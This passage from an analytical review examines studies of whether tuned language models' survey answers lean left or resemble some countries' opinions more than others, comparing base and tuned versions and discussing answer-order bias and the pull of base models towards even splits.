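OpinionQA's similarity score combines the direction of a model's answers with their spread, so it is poorly suited to testing whether tuning moves a model to the left. Aldahoul and colleagues built a scale from the Cooperative Election Study (CES) that measures only direction. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they used it to place 43 models among American voters. On the 2022 questions, the average respondent who identified as a Strong Democrat scored −3.06 and the average Strong Republican about +4.2.

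Every model plotted fell on the Democratic side of zero. The most liberal, including GPT-4o and Gemma 27B, were well to the left of the average Strong Democrat. The most conservative, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE, were only slightly to the right of the average Weak Democrat.

To find out where this lean comes from, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same questions to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and kept the most common answer.

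Most of the base models scored within about one point of respondents who identified with neither party. Only Llama's base version on the 2022 questions did not, scoring −1.73, between Weak and Strong Democrats. After tuning, all three families scored near the Strong Democrats. Their scores were around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and ranged from −1.84 to −2.66 on the 2024 questions, where the average Strong Democrat scored −2.53.

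| Family | Leftward shift, 2022 questions | Leftward shift, 2024 questions | Conservative answers in 2022, base | Conservative answers in 2022, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 46% | 20% |

These shifts are large. Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions covers nearly half the distance between the average Strong Republican and the average Strong Democrat. Three companies' models started in different places and finished close together, so a chance feature of one developer's tuning data is unlikely to explain the agreement.

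Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the partisan lean or greatly amplifies it. "Introduces" seems fair for Falcon and Qwen but not for Llama, whose base version already had more than half the tuned version's lean on the 2022 questions.

They also suggest that tuning makes a model's positions more coherent, because the variance of its answers fell from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen, from 0.97 to 0.67 for Falcon and from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama. But this fall restates the leftward shift and is not separate evidence of coherence. When every answer counts as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal), the variance depends only on the share p of conservative answers, and equals 4p(1 − p). If a model goes from 46% conservative answers to 20%, its variance must fall from about 0.99 to 0.64, whichever answers change.

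According to the paper's introduction, most models' answers are about as mixed as the median voter's, but in its results they are about as mixed as those of strong partisans.

### How much the base positions can bear

The weakest part of this comparison is the base model's position. All the questions are binary, so a base model that answers "support" or "oppose" with little regard to content will give roughly as many conservative answers as liberal ones and end up in the middle, as a moderate voter would.

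Aldahoul and colleagues checked that their base models were not simply choosing answers by their order. They dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version picked the first answer on every question. In the three families they kept, the most common answer was the same under both orders more than 85% of the time. This rules out choosing by order alone, but it does not show that the answers express a political position, since a model could prefer the word "support" wherever it appears.

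*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put 1,222 yes-or-no political questions to base and tuned models and recorded the probability of "yes". A base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222, and its tuned version answered "no" to 1,156. The base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama was less extreme but hardly more informative. Its probability of "yes" averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 percentage points across questions. After tuning, the average was 50% and the standard deviation was 41 points. The base model gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities on most questions, while the tuned model strongly favored one or the other.

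Keeping only the most common of ten answers hides how strong a model's preference is. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave "yes" an average probability of only 55%, but it favoured "yes" in 860 of the 1,222 questions. Part of the apparent move from the centre to the left may therefore be a move from weak preferences to firm ones. The evidence for the tuned models' positions is much stronger than the evidence for the base models'.

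Some researchers doubt that surveys can measure base models at all. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Labat and colleagues, who stopped assessing base models this way because the answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt. If they are right in general, any chart that draws an arrow from a base model to its tuned version places only the tuned model reliably.

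The prompt is another difficulty because it starts with an instruction, "Pretend you are a U.S. voter", and base models have not been trained to follow instructions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether this role-play produces the lean in tuned models. They reworded the prompt, removed the instruction to pretend, or asked the model to answer as a language model, then measured agreement with the original answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among the 33 models that took sides under every version, agreement averaged 0.77 with reworded prompts, 0.72 without the instruction to pretend, and 0.62 when answering as a language model.

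The role-play therefore does not create the pattern in most models. But Falcon 3, one of the three families in the base-and-tuned test, was among the less stable. Its figures were 0.52, 0.62 and 0.40, compared with 0.86, 0.92 and 0.66 for Qwen.

The comparison also covers only three model families. It tests each one before any tuning and again after both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so it cannot show which of the two caused the shift.

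### Beside legislators, and issue by issue

The same models look more moderate when compared with members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. Aldahoul and colleagues asked them to vote as members of the House of Representatives on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards, and placed them on a map with 1,327 real members of Congress. On the main partisan dimension, most models fell between the two parties. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually link to civil rights, most were more liberal than the typical Democrat. In a similar exercise with 1,749 Supreme Court cases, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, but many were near the middle of the court.

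Part of the explanation is that the parties are further apart in Congress than among ordinary voters. But the wider gap cannot explain why the models' ranking also changes. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models when it answered as a voter and among the most conservative when it voted as a legislator.

Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or a case rarely makes its political direction obvious. The direction of a survey question about banning assault rifles, by contrast, is clear. A model that cannot tell which side a bill belongs to will vote sometimes with one side and sometimes with the other, so its average position will fall near the centre. The models' votes on Supreme Court cases split almost evenly between the two sides, which this account explains better than principled moderation does.

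*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models answer Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find a matching party, and vote on real referendum proposals. The models sided with the left on Smartvote's general principles and with the centre-right on the referendums. The paper's preferred explanation is that models reject more proposals, whatever their politics, when the question states the costs. Because left-wing parties recommend change more often, rejecting proposals looks like a move to the right. If that explanation is right, a model would look more liberal on an American survey item that doesn't mention a policy's costs than on a detailed bill.

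The models' positions also vary by issue, even among models with nearly the same overall score. On the scale below, 0 is the average Strong Democrat and 1 is the average Strong Republican. All model figures are for tuned versions on the 2022 questions.

| Issue | Median voter | Falcon 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.26 | 1.23 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
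| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Health care | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

On government spending, all three models are to the left of the average Strong Democrat. On abortion, Falcon 3 is to the right of the average Strong Republican, while Qwen is slightly to the left of the average Strong Democrat. Saying that "tuned models resemble Strong Democrats" is true of their totals but can be badly wrong about a given issue. The figures for individual issues need some caution because there were only four questions on immigration and six on abortion, each with two possible answers, so one changed answer can move a model a long way.

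Across all the models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average Strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average Strong Republican's. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute models' overall moderation to strong positions that cancel out. This fits a few models, such as GLM 5 Turbo, which scored 1.92 on immigration and −1.23 on spending. For most of the others, the conservative positions are too few or too weak to offset much of the liberal ones.

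These findings all come from questions that force a choice between two sides, which people rarely ask a chatbot. The OpinionQA researchers left open whether a liberal tilt in multiple-choice answers would also appear in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues took the opening questions from 1,019 real political conversations between American users and ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other models then judged whether each reply, including ChatGPT's originals, was liberal, conservative or neutral. In the 883 cases where all three judges gave usable verdicts, most replies were neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 81% for ChatGPT. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 6 percentage points for ChatGPT and 24 for Mistral.

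The tilt therefore carries over to conversation, but much more weakly than the survey answers would suggest. The judges are a weak point because their agreement with one another was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect, and each judged replies from its own company among others.

### Other tests on newer pairs

Tuning also made three models more likely to give a neutral answer when a question allowed one. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported each post's position, opposed it, were neutral or were not sure. Between the matched base and tuned versions, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from none to 11.4% for a Llama model, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B.

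This is consistent with the leftward shift on the CES questions, which had no "neutral" option. But a binary survey turns some answers that would have been neutral into support or opposition, and it does this more often for tuned models than for base ones. A forced-choice comparison may therefore exaggerate how much tuning increases a model's partisanship. However, the posts come from politicians in many countries, so they cannot show which Americans the tuned models resemble when those models take sides.

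Tuning can also leave a model's leanings roughly unchanged. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses pairs of groups from OpinionQA and scores which of the two a model agrees with more, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The experimenters controlled the mix of views in the tuning text. They scored versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B before the final stage of tuning, when the text for any earlier stage had been balanced between the two groups. The scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 and were mostly near 0.5. These are small models in a laboratory exercise, and some of the scores are not very close to 0.5, but the results suggest that turning a base model into an assistant does not automatically shift it leftward.

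Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to the view that base models start in the centre, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They tested base versions of Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3, as well as OLMo 3 after instruction tuning and again after preference tuning. They used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, including one on whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. To reduce the effect of phrasing, they put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version. This gave 2,160 answers per statement, compared with ten per question in the CES comparison.

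They then compared the models' stances on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, with the stances in the models' training text. The correlation was 0.88. It already appeared in most of the base models and persisted through both stages of OLMo 3's tuning. On this evidence, most base models have political leanings, and tuning does not replace them with unrelated ones.

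This result and the seemingly opposite one from Aldahoul and colleagues can both be true, because this kind of correlation measures whether a model is more favourable to the same issues as its training text, not how strongly it favours them. Suppose a base model supports environmental protection with a stance of 0.2 and a larger welfare state with 0.1, where 1 is complete support and 0 is an even split. If tuning raises these to 0.8 and 0.4, the model moves a long way to the left, but its correlation with the training text stays the same. This may have happened with Llama 3.1 70B, whose base version already leaned Democratic on the 2022 questions and whose tuned version leaned further the same way. Qwen 2.5 7B is harder to explain this way, because nearly half of its base version's answers were conservative.

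## Which countries' opinions models resemble

Tuned models' answers are closer to those of people in the United States and Canada than to those of people in Egypt, Jordan or Myanmar. Several research teams have found versions of this pattern with different models and ways of asking. Far fewer have compared a tuned model with its base version country by country, so it is much less clear how much of the pattern comes from tuning.

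Most of this work uses two surveys. Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys cover politics, religion, technology and views of other countries. The World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists have run since 1981, asks about family, trust, religion, democracy and morals. Its latest round required a probability sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country.

### One model and 2,556 questions

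Durmus and colleagues made the first large comparison across countries in 2023. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,203 questions from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey. They asked one tuned Anthropic model the questions and compared the probabilities it gave each answer letter with each country's answers, using raw respondent counts. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Shuffling the answer options left the main conclusions largely unchanged.

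One weakness of this ranking is that the countries did not all answer the same questions. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) point out in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that the pollsters asked most of the questions in only a few countries. A country's score is an average over the questions its people answered, so it depends partly on which questions they were asked.

Even though the model's answers are closest to Americans', they can still differ widely from them. The model gave almost no probability to preferring a strong economy to a good democracy, an answer common among Americans, Turks and Russians. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it gave 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose, and 67.3% to "depends on the situation". On a similar question about drinking alcohol, no more than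 7% of people chose "depends on the situation" in any of the seven countries that Ryan and colleagues examined.

Durmus and colleagues report in a footnote that they varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This surprised them, because earlier work had found that the amount of RLHF can greatly change a model's political preferences. Tuning is an obvious possible cause of the American tilt because most of the people who judged replies for this model's RLHF were North Americans, with demographics that roughly matched the US census. However, the written principles used in its further tuning encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

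The footnote gives no figures, and comparing models with different amounts of RLHF is not the same as testing a base model. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that each additional round of American judgements pulls a model closer to American opinion. The tilt could come from the mostly English training text or from an earlier stage of tuning.

### Testing a match against the average country

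Liu and colleagues largely avoided the problem of unequal question sets by using only the latest round of the WVS, which ran from 2017 to 2022. They kept the 144 of its 259 questions that were about opinions and dropped those about knowledge or personal experience. They compared eight tuned models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with people in 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1's average similarity was 0.897 to the United States, 0.895 to Chile, 0.788 to Myanmar and 0.786 to Egypt. By this measure, its answers were about twice as far from Egyptians' as from Americans'.

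Raw scores like these favour countries whose opinions are typical. Suppose 50% of people worldwide agree with a statement, compared with 52% in country A and 80% in country B, and a model's estimate is 60%. The model scores 0.92 with A and 0.80 with B, while the worldwide figure would score 0.98 with A and 0.70 with B. Although the model's raw score is higher with A, it is a worse guide to A than the worldwide figure and a better guide to B.

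Liu and colleagues made this comparison for every country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the all-country average did, and it beat the average for some other rich countries, including Canada. It did worse than the average for most countries, and clearly worse for Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Three of the other models, Aya-23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, did not beat the average for any country.

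The comparison with the average also helps explain the odd result that Slovakia and Mongolia were among DeepSeek-R1's six best matches. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up these countries' views indirectly, from regional media or texts in related languages. A simpler explanation is that opinion in both countries is close to the average, which matched them even better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

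China, by contrast, was among DeepSeek-R1's six worst matches, although a Chinese company built the model and it handles Chinese well. DeepSeek-R1's ranking of countries resembled those of other models, such as GPT-4. A shortage of training text in Chinese is unlikely to explain China's low score, though shortages in other languages may contribute to low scores elsewhere, as Liu and colleagues propose.

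The wording of the prompt affects what these scores mean. Liu and colleagues asked models for percentages based on their understanding of "how humans may respond". A model that follows this instruction estimates the opinions of humanity, so its answers should be near the average of all countries. The American tilt in their results is therefore a tilt in the models' estimates of what people in general think.

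The country rankings were stable when the researchers shuffled the answer options. Each model's new country scores correlated with its original ones at 0.97 or higher.

### How precisely anyone can place a model

Other research places models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten survey questions to two dimensions. One runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on this map.

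Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models and 88 countries. Two models declined too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, landed in its self-expression half. GPT-4o scored 3.66 on the first axis and 0.18 on the second, close to the earlier average for GPT models of 3.35 and 0.50.

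The models' exact positions were much less stable. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the same questions with neutral, friendly and combative instructions. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between real countries, but moved one small Qwen model by only 0.11. On average, both the friendly and combative tones moved models towards self-expression and secular values.

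They also compared the noise in each model's answers, from random variation and rewording, with the differences between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This makes it risky to say that one model is culturally closer to, say, Sweden than another model is. It doesn't cast the same doubt on the general Western placement, because models that are all similarly Western would differ little from one another and so fail this test easily. (Half a map is a broad target, though.)

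### Naming a country and switching language

A user in Cairo or Hanoi might get answers closer to local opinion by naming the country or writing in the local language. Naming the country usually helps. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites Tao and colleagues' finding that doing so improved the match for 71–81% of countries in later GPT versions. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers appeared to become most similar to those of people in that country.

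A better average can still hide caricature. When asked how a Russian would answer the question on sex between unmarried adults, the Anthropic model raised "morally unacceptable" from 0.8% to 73.9%. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. More Russians called such relationships acceptable than unacceptable, so the model was wrong even if the prompt, by asking about "someone", invited the single most likely answer. It made a similar mistake about Turkey, answering that a Turk would mostly disagree that people are better off in a free market, when most Turks agreed.

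The two main studies seem to contradict each other on the effect of switching language. Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found that the model's answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries. In one example, 57% of Turkish respondents thought the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. The model gave that answer when asked in English how a Turkish person would respond, but gave the opposite answer when asked in Turkish.

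Liu and colleagues tested eight languages in ten countries and report that switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The comparisons covered eight models, each with three kinds of prompt. The first named no country, the second told the model to pretend to be from the country, and the third also gave it five examples of how people there had answered. The table shows average scores across the eight models for six of the ten countries.

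| Country | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, told to pretend | Local language, told to pretend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

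Switching language worked about as well as naming the country for China and Germany, better for Japan and Vietnam, and worse for South Korea. Doing both worked best for all six countries. The language made almost no difference for Uruguay, perhaps because Spanish is not specific to one country. When the researchers changed only the language, all ten of DeepSeek-R1's scores rose, but GPT-5's scores for Germany, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay fell slightly.

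The studies disagree partly because they counted different results as success. Durmus and colleagues mainly asked whether the speakers of a language became the model's closest match. Liu and colleagues asked whether the model's score with the speakers' country rose at all. A model's score with China, for example, can rise from 0.81 to 0.84 while the model remains closer to the United States.

The studies also differed in method. The first used letter probabilities and had the model translate the questions, while the second used stated percentages and the official WVS translations. Poor translation is probably not the main cause, because native speakers rated samples of the model's translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. The wording of the prompt may matter more. Asking in Chinese how people may respond, unlike asking the model to select an option, suggests which people the researcher means,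 so the model may simply be estimating a different population's views.

The age and size of the models may matter as well. Liu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that switching to Chinese lowered the match with China for the two smallest and raised it for the four largest. Switching to German showed no such clear pattern, and lowered the match with Germany for four of the six sizes. Neither study varied one of these differences while holding the others fixed, so they remain possible explanations.

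### Which years' opinions

Models also seem to match recent opinion better than older opinion. Liu and colleagues used 75 questions asked in three rounds of the WVS (2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the latest round best.

The test covers few countries and may be biased towards this result. Using data from the latest round, the researchers kept only countries where a model's score was within 0.02 of the all-country average's score, which left six for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Because the models usually scored below the average, this selection tends to favour countries whose latest answers a model happened to match well, and the match would probably be weaker in any other round. It also leaves out Egypt, Myanmar and most other poorly matched countries.

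Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result: present-day people judged the replies in tuning, and more text is available from recent years than from earlier ones. They tested only tuned models. Testing a base model, which learns from the text but not from the judges, would help to separate these explanations.

### Base and tuned versions, country by country

The most direct evidence on what tuning does to a model's resemblance to different countries comes from small models released in 2023 and early 2024. Ryan and colleagues tested nine models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two were base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven were tuned versions of them. To compare countries fairly, they kept the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that all of seven countries had answered. For each model they subtracted its similarity to another country from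 its similarity to the United States. Here are the results for Llama 2, in percentage points:

| Compared with | US lead, base model | US lead, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model's opinions were slightly closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', while the chat model's were closer to Americans'. The same reversal occurred in the Mistral family. The United States gained no significant lead in similarity over Germany or Australia.

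That last result suggests a move towards a group of countries with similar opinions, not towards the United States alone. On the question about drinking alcohol, about 7% of Americans' answers would have to change to match Australians', compared with about 70% to match Jordanians'. A model can hardly move towards American opinion on such a question without also moving towards Australian opinion.

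These figures are differences, so they do not show that tuning brought any model closer to Americans in absolute terms. The United States may have gained its lead only because its score fell least, as happened with liberals in the OpinionQA comparison. Because a base model's answers can drift towards an even split, Nigeria's 2.5-point lead may only mean that Nigerians' answers were closer to that split.

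Ryan and colleagues repeated the test on two Chinese model families. Yi's chat version moved further from Jordan, China and Nigeria relative to the United States, while the gaps for Qwen's chat version stayed roughly the same. Yi received instruction tuning but no preference tuning, and its developers drew on a set of example replies written almost entirely in Chinese. So this kind of shift can happen without preference tuning or a Western developer. This fits the footnote by Durmus and colleagues, since more RLHF would make little difference if the shift had already happened during instruction tuning. Whether Llama 2's shift happened at that stage is unknown, because Meta never released the version between instruction tuning and preference tuning.

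A separate test shows why one cannot infer a tuned model's opinions from the judgements used to train it. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model that trained Starling, one of the Mistral-based models, to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking correlated closely (0.93) with the favourability ratings Americans gave in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling itself ranked countries much as the base version of Mistral did. Ryan and colleagues infer that preference tuning has little effect on topics that its training examples don't cover.

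Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested a newer and larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, in its base version and after each of the three stages of tuning that produced Tülu 3. At each stage the model received descriptions of real WVS respondents from twelve countries, including their country, age, religion and general outlook, and predicted how each had answered. The study therefore measured imitation rather than the model's default answers. It covered six questions and 10,000 predictions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions were as spread out as the real answers.

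| Stage | Spread relative to people | Correct predictions | Distance from people's answers (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| After preference tuning (DPO) | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
| After training on checkable answers | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.69 |

Instruction tuning removed half the spread and barely improved the predictions. The later stages restored little of that spread. The base model's excess spread had a drawback, since when the model was wrong about an individual, it tended to be further off. None of the four versions predicted individuals as well as a rule that always gives each question's most common answer, which would have been right 52.6% of the time. Even so, the base model came closest to the overall distribution of people's answers.

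Ziaei reports that during tuning the model also lost more of the spread in answers for non-Western countries than for Western ones. This gap widened when Ziaei trained the preference-tuned version further on WVS answers. The extra training raised accuracy to 57.9%, but the model's predictions for Nigerians then had only 11% of the real spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries. A smaller Qwen model showed only a small gap at every stage. This loss of spread differs from the shift that Ryan and colleagues measured, because a model can make Nigerians' answers too similar to one another without making them resemble Americans' answers.

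Tuning moves different models in different directions when local custom conflicts with personal preference. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from four families on such conflicts. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards favouring the individual's preference, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards favouring the cultural norm.

Nobody has yet settled whether tuning made the current leading models' opinions more American. Outsiders cannot test this for GPT-5 without its base version, but they could test it for Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two of the models Liu and colleagues used, because Meta and Alibaba have published the base versions.

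## Answer order and the pull towards even splits

A base model can resemble moderate Americans without having any consistent answer to the questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that base models' answers depend largely on the letters and order of the options. When researchers cancel out those effects, the answers split nearly evenly across the options, so the model looks most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided. If they are right, some of the rankings of groups and countries given so far measure how much people within each one disagree with each other rather than whose opinions a model reproduces.

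### From a preference for "A" to an even split

Their main test uses the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about topics such as their sex, income, health insurance and employment. They took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 survey and put them to 43 base and tuned models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability of each answer letter, as OpinionQA does, and compared the results with census records for about 3.2 million people.

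The spread of a base model's answers hardly depended on the question. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Yet a given base model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions. Larger models gave more spread-out answers, whatever the question was about.

To find out why, the researchers varied the order of the options but kept the letters in alphabetical order, so that each option appeared beside "A" equally often. A model that responded only to content would choose "A" half the time on a two-option question and a quarter of the time on a four-option one. Every model's rate differed substantially from these. The preference for "A" was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Reversing the order of "male"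 and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men.

They then shuffled both the letters and the positions of the answers to separate their effects. In base models, the effect of the letter was more widespread, and the effect of position shrank more as models grew. They suspected that small models favour "A" because many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced "B" with "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models favoured "I". Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat weakened the effect of the letter but strengthened the effect of position, so changing the labels alone does not fix the problem.

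Survey designers randomise the options to deal with order effects in people, and the same remedy works for language models. The researchers put each question to the model in every possible order, which is 24 orders for a question with four options, and averaged the probability of each answer. They stopped at 5,000 orders for long lists, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. After this averaging, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly on every question.

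Tuned models' averaged answers varied much more from question to question, so the questions' content clearly had some effect. But tuning did not consistently bring the answers closer to the census, and only the largest models clearly improved. GPT-4 came closest, yet its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. That is a poor result, because a model could pass this test on any yes-or-no question by always giving the more common answer.

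The results were much the same when the researchers tried eight other prompts on the models with public weights, including an interview format and instructions borrowed from OpinionQA. They also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each model's earlier answers included in the prompt. A simple classifier could tell the resulting synthetic respondents from real census respondents more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

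### Why an even split looks like a moderate

Suppose a town asks its residents whether they support a new tram line. Renters split 50/50, while homeowners support it 80/20. A model that answers at random also splits 50/50. With two options, the Wasserstein similarity score is 1 minus the difference between the two shares of support, so the model scores 1.00 with renters and 0.70 with homeowners. The model therefore appears to reflect renters' opinions, even though its answers are random.

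The table adds shopkeepers, who oppose the line by 80/20, and three other models.

| Model's answers | Renters (50/50) | Homeowners (80/20 for) | Shopkeepers (80/20 against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Leaning towards support, 60/40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Always "support" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Always the first option, answers averaged over both orders | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

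A model that leans towards the homeowners' view still matches renters best until its support for that view passes 65%. The divided group's advantage can therefore hide a weak preference. Comparing homeowners with shopkeepers is more informative because the two groups are equally one-sided, so a model with no preference must score the same with both.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, where each model seemed to best match the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. On the Pew questions in OpinionQA, the groups closest to an even split were people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. People aged 65 and over were the furthest from it among age groups, as were widowed people among marital groups. These are the base models' reported best and worst matches. The pull towards even splits can explain them without any theory about who wrote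 the training text, and can also explain why base models from two companies agreed.

The table's last row shows a limitation of averaging over answer orders. A model that always picks the first option never gives a divided answer, yet its average looks like a divided public. The average correctly shows that the model has no preference between the options, but the even split is partly a product of the method. This limitation is less serious because the larger base models often split nearly evenly before any averaging, and the link between divided groups and high similarity also appeared with the options in their original order.

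### Census facts and opinions

Census questions are arguably a strange test of opinion, because they concern facts about "this person" and the prompt describes nobody. An even split is sensible when the question is whether an unknown person is male or female. A question about gun control is different, since a model may have learned a typical answer to it.

The researchers anticipated this and repeated the analysis with about 1,500 Pew questions and about 2,300 questions from the cross-national surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA. Every model's answers were closer to an even split than to those of any of 60 American groups or 60 national populations. Again, the models were more similar to groups that were more divided. The objection therefore can't be dismissed just because of the subject of the census questions.

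These repeats left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, and that is a serious gap. The paper suggests that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans "could be an artifact of systematic biases", but the researchers never tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the model that showed the shift most clearly, on opinion questions. Among the models they did test, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were exceptions. Before averaging, their similarity scores on the Pew questions did not follow how divided the groups were. All three are tuned and used the most computation in their initial training, which makes them the closest of the group to today's models.

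Comparing the OpinionQA scores for liberals and conservatives provides a further check. The base model davinci scored almost the same with both groups. If its answers were close to an even split, the two groups' answers must be about equally far from an even split. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.038 higher with liberals. A difference in how divided the groups are therefore cannot explain that gap. The order in which Pew listed the options cannot explain it either, because the gap persisted when the OpinionQA researchers shuffled them.

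The income result is less secure. A model that always gives the same answer favours groups that mostly agree with that answer, just as an even split favours divided groups. In the table, the model that always says "support" matches homeowners better than renters. Text-davinci-003's answers were extremely concentrated, and richer Americans' answers are further from an even split than poorer Americans'. So part of that model's apparent move from matching poorer Americans to matching richer ones could come from the narrowing of its answers. The same effect could explain why tuning nearly closed the gap between older and younger people.

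### Two answer orders, and a score that starts from an even split

The order check by Aldahoul and colleagues counts against the objection. After they dropped Mistral Nemo, which always chose the first option, the other three base models gave the same most common answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. A model that always chose the first option would never have given the same answer in both orders, and a model that answered at random would have done so about half the time.

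Agreement between the two answer orders does not show that a preference is strong. One base model in four failed the check completely, so an untested base model might fail it too.

The objection is weaker for the tuned models in that comparison, because random answers could produce the base models' central position but could not put all three tuned models close to the average Strong Democrat.

Base models carry some information about what people think. *SimBench*, which covers 20 sets of human answers to survey questions, moral dilemmas and other tasks, is scaled so that an even split averages 0 and a perfect match scores 100. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, compared with 40.8 for the best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ten of the 45 models, including some tuned ones, scored below zero.

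In the benchmark's best-known result, which covers 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the benefit of tuning fell steadily as people's disagreement grew and vanished where their answers reached about 80% of the maximum possible entropy. The paper's explanation is that base models preserve the variety of human opinion while tuning removes it. But the score divides a model's error on each question by the average error of an even split over the whole set of questions, so a model that always split its answers evenly would score close to 100 on the most divisive questions and below 0 on those where people agree. Some of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may therefore come from a pull towards even splits.

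The comparison also used letter probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, so tuning is not the only difference between them.

### Whether models react to wording as people do

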